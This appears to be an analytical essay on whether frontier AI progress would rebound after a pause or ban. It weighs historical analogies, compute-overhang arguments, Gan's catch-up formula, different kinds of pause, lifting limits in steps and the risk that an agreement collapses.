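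A ban also drives away money and people. Investors can come back quickly, but students who chose another career mostly don't.

Finally, a ban reduces demand for the input. AI developers are among the biggest buyers of graphics chips, so chip makers would probably invest less if AI stopped. Drivers attempting the land speed record bought hardly any jet engines, so jet engines improved at the same pace without them.

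Heninger also extends the fall in American nuclear reactor costs between 1963 and 1966 to the present. If that trend had continued, reactors would now be about a million times cheaper than they are. Yet people who blame regulation for the high cost expect only a tenfold saving from reform, so even they do not predict a return to trend. The example mainly shows the danger of extending four years of data over six decades, which Heninger partly concedes. He concludes that AI progress would most likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban.

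### How much the search proves

A graph tests the idea only if an outside force stopped the technology while its main input kept improving. Heninger does not say how many of his several hundred graphs meet that condition. If only four or five do, one partial catch-up among them does not suggest that catch-up is rare. His search is good evidence that such halts are unusual, but it provides little evidence about what happens after one.

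A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog raises a different objection. Progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so a pause doesn't build up potential for rapid progress afterward. AI may depend mainly on compute, which will keep getting cheaper even if frontier AI is paused. If so, most of the graphs are poor comparisons, and the best is the land speed record, where the engine mattered more than anything else.

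Other readers proposed warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly ended battleship building and limited the size of new ships. The limits lapsed in 1936. During the Second World War the United States built 141 aircraft carriers, most of them small, and by one reader's figures its navy's tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years, so the carriers were far more useful than they would have been in 1922.

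Heninger looked into this and found tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show a rebound for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He decided the figures were too poor to use, because they mixed warships with supply vessels and active ships with reserves, and in places they seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He found no figures for the period that were accurate even to within a factor of two.

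He also raised an objection that better data would not resolve. The size of a navy depends mostly on whether the country expects to fight, and the United States would have built carriers in 1942 with or without a treaty. Heninger has the stronger argument here. The treaty years are more useful as evidence of how people behave under a cap. American designers got more performance out of ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty. AI companies under a cap on compute would have the same incentive to get more out of every permitted training run.

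### Back to the curve, or back to the old pace

The dispute about AI is over which of two simple models applies when a company pauses. Zach Stein-Perlman described both for AI Impacts in 2023. In the first, the company jumps to where it would have been without the pause. In the second, it resumes at its old pace and stays behind schedule.

His questions suggest an experiment that could tell them apart, though nobody has run it. Suppose someone in 2018 had trained a model with as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If the model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and AI would leap forward once companies could use their stored-up chips. If it would have been much worse, the methods and practice gained in the years between mattered, and a paused company would still need years of similar work.

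Stein-Perlman expects less than full catch-up partly because developers would miss the lessons of skipped training runs, and partly because progress speeds up later progress. Better models help with research, earn revenue, attract investors and staff, and generate data for their successors. These gains would slow or stop during a pause.

In the first model, a company that pauses alone regains its lead when it restarts, but in the second it loses the lead permanently.

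Gan's model is close to the first of these, and it shows how violent a release could be. Suppose all capability research stops at the start of Gan's 18-month run-up to AI that outperforms top experts, while compute keeps growing at its usual rate. The speed at which companies could do research then doubles every year. If a milestone would normally arrive after *t* years, then after a pause of *P* years it arrives at *t′*, where

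2^t′ = 2^t + 2^P − 1

For the last milestone, *t* is 1.5, and the formula gives:

| Length of pause | Time from restart to top-expert AI | Delay compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 1 year | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 43 months |

A three-year pause makes the remaining progress five times as fast, but that progress still finishes almost two years later than it would have without the pause. Safety researchers get 36 extra months with the models that exist when the pause starts, but about 14 fewer months with stronger ones. Whether the pause helps their research overall depends on how much more they learn from the stronger models.

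These restart times are probably too short, because the formula leaves out skills lost during the pause and what developers would have learned from the skipped training runs. A pause that starts later also causes a longer delay, since less of the climb is left for catching up. A one-year pause that starts a year into the climb delays the end by nine months instead of five. Gan finds that even if nobody learns anything about safety, a one-year pause lowers the risk of catastrophe if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later.

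### Would the backlog grow?

The table assumes that compute grows normally during the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, argues that it would not. Frontier AI needs chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including software for very large training runs and enough skilled people in one place. A pause reduces demand for all of these, so chip makers invest less, companies do less research and fewer people enter the field. Many of the missing steps also have to happen in order, so extra money after the pause could not speed them up much. Progress should not spike after a pause that slowed every input, though it might if the pause held back only one while the others grew quickly.

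The essay also argues that researchers lose time with advanced models only if companies use up the backlog faster than AI would otherwise have passed through the same levels. Someone who already expects AI to pass through those levels in a year or two would therefore expect to lose little time unless the backlog is used up within months. Gan's table shows that this could happen, but only if the supply of chips continues.

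Readers replied that a real pause would probably be a cap on the largest training runs, not a halt to everything. Companies would still need chips to serve customers, and hobbyists and small laboratories would find ways to run models more cheaply. One reader estimated that in a three-year pause chips would improve 64-fold, algorithms would improve another 64-fold, and companies would become willing to spend eight times as much on a run. The largest run after the pause would then have about 32,000 times the effective compute of the largest run before it.

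The figure for chips is too high, because it assumes three new generations of graphics card in three years, and Nvidia takes about two years to release each one. But the total is more plausible than it looks. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute used in the biggest training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year. Better training algorithms raise the effective growth to a factor of over 10, and improvements made after the initial training raise it to over 30. Three years of growth at 30 times a year is a factor of 27,000, so the reader was in effect describing three ordinary years of progress arriving all at once.

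The author replied that Nvidia surely plans around expected demand, and asked what would happen if the pause lasted ten years. That is a fair question about a long pause. In a short one, chip makers would still have orders from companies that serve existing models, so the readers have the stronger case.

Later work suggests that research on algorithms would continue under a cap too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many of a list of known innovations people could have developed under caps of different sizes. It concludes that a low enough cap, such as five Nvidia H100 chips per owner, may slow algorithmic progress. It also concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow such research in rival countries, which have far more chips than that. A cap aimed only at the largest runs would leave companies with far more chips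 still.

### What current proposals would freeze

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training above a set amount of compute. Chip factories and smaller experiments would carry on.

The AI Futures Project's options for the United States go further in some ways, though none would stop anyone from buying chips. After a full stop to frontier training, a rule could require companies to reserve at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave 5 percent for improving capabilities, and the group assumes that the safety research would contribute about as much again. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, so better models would take longer to speed up that research.

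In June 2026, Anthropic called for developers and governments to have a way to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI together. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote the call (Quartz, 2026). Their condition was that several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

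Some proposals call for much longer pauses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would delay AI far more capable than humans until people can build it safely, possibly for decades, and would introduce the restrictions in stages. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its Plan A includes a five-year stop. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), frontier development halts in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restarts in 2040.

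### Four kinds of pause

In the model adapted from Nelson and Phelps, the size of the rebound depends on λ′, the rate at which unused possibilities accumulate during a pause. For AI, these possibilities are the better systems that could be built with available chips and ideas. The growth rates above roughly indicate how much chips and ideas each contribute. If effective compute grows 10-fold a year and physical compute grows 4.5-fold, physical compute accounts for about 65 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale and algorithms for the other 35 percent.

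The table uses the earlier illustrative numbers for a fast technology, with a normal growth rate of 0.5 a year and a three-year pause. The values of λ′ are judgements. In the linear form, the speed of catch-up rises without limit as the gap widens, while the logistic form sets a maximum speed.

| What stops | λ′ | Speed at release, linear | Speed at release, logistic | Permanent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
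| Only the largest training runs | 0.45 | 9.6 times normal | 2.5 times | 4 months |
| AI research, while chips improve | 0.25 | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 18 months |
| AI research and chips | 0 | Normal | Normal | 3 years |
| One country only | 0.25 to 0.5 | 4.4 to 11.4 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times | 0 to 18 months |

**A cap on the largest runs** leaves almost everything else growing, so it produces the largest rebound of the three universal pauses. But the table overstates that rebound, because practice stands still in the model. Under a cap, companies would use many of their new ideas straight away in the runs they could still do. At 2.2 times a year, better algorithms alone would make a run of fixed size about 11 times as effective after three years. Capability would keep rising during the pause, so the rebound at the end would be smaller. The backlog would be mostly chips, along with ideas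 that only work at large scale.

**A stop to AI research while chips improve** is the standard scenario for a five-year ban. The value of 0.25 is half the normal rate. This is below the 65 percent share of physical compute because companies would buy fewer chips under a ban. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because even though an inspector can find a data centre, people can keep thinking about algorithms and testing them on a few chips.

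**A stop to both** leaves no backlog, so progress resumes at its old speed and everything arrives three years late. The delay may be even longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives lead times of about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory and two to five years for the largest data centres. If construction had stopped as well, developers would spend their first years after the pause on old machines. They would also have lost some of their know-how, as the makers of Fogbank did.

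**A country that pauses alone** can become a true latecomer, but more slowly than the size of its lead suggests. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind, which is close to the present gap between Chinese and American developers, and gets 81 percent of its early progress from copying the leader. Once the leader halts, the follower has less to copy each month, so it needs a full year to catch up. After that it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the old leader's full speed at the same level of capability.

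By Gan's calculation, the old leader can therefore pause for three years, restart with its much larger stock of chips, and still reach top-expert AI first, even though the follower overtakes it during the pause. This result depends on how much the follower relies on copying, which Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's guesses about the lag and the catch-up time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

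### Lifting the limits in steps

All the speeds in the table are for limits that disappear in a day. If regulators instead raise a ceiling on compute step by step, they control how fast developers use the backlog. For the thousandfold backlog of chips from a five-year ban, suppose unrestricted compute would keep doubling every six months. If the ceiling doubles every three months, training compute grows at twice its normal speed and returns to trend in five years. If the ceiling doubles every month, training compute grows at six times its normal speed and returns to trend in one year.

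Stein-Perlman advises governments to plan how a limit will end before they impose it, for example by raising the ceiling gradually or by replacing it with safety tests for each large training run. Heninger's examples suggest that restrictions often end this way. In 1975, for instance, biologists replaced their pause with guidelines.

The weakness of lifting a pause gradually is that the backlog lasts longer, and until it is gone, somebody can break the rules and use what is left.

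### If the agreement collapses

Stein-Perlman lists several ways a ceiling could vanish suddenly. It could expire without being extended, a court could strike it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's progress could repeal it. Halts do sometimes end suddenly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but their laboratories kept designing bombs. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever.

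A growing backlog can make a pause more likely to collapse. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, a follower that secretly resumed on the first day would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it waited a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, so it needs closer and more expensive monitoring. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, still far short of Plan A's five years.

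Gan made up the values that each country places on winning and on safety, so the dates are only illustrations. But the mechanism is plausible, and it works against pauses that let the supply of chips keep growing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also lists a stock of unused compute among the ways a pause can backfire.

If the deal collapsed, an all-out race would probably follow, so developers might spend more than they would have without a pause and overshoot the old trend. Plan A tries to limit the compute available for such a race. Each side could destroy what the other has built since signing the deal, either with remote kill switches or because the new data centres are in third countries. Developers would then restart with several years of new ideas but few of the new chips.
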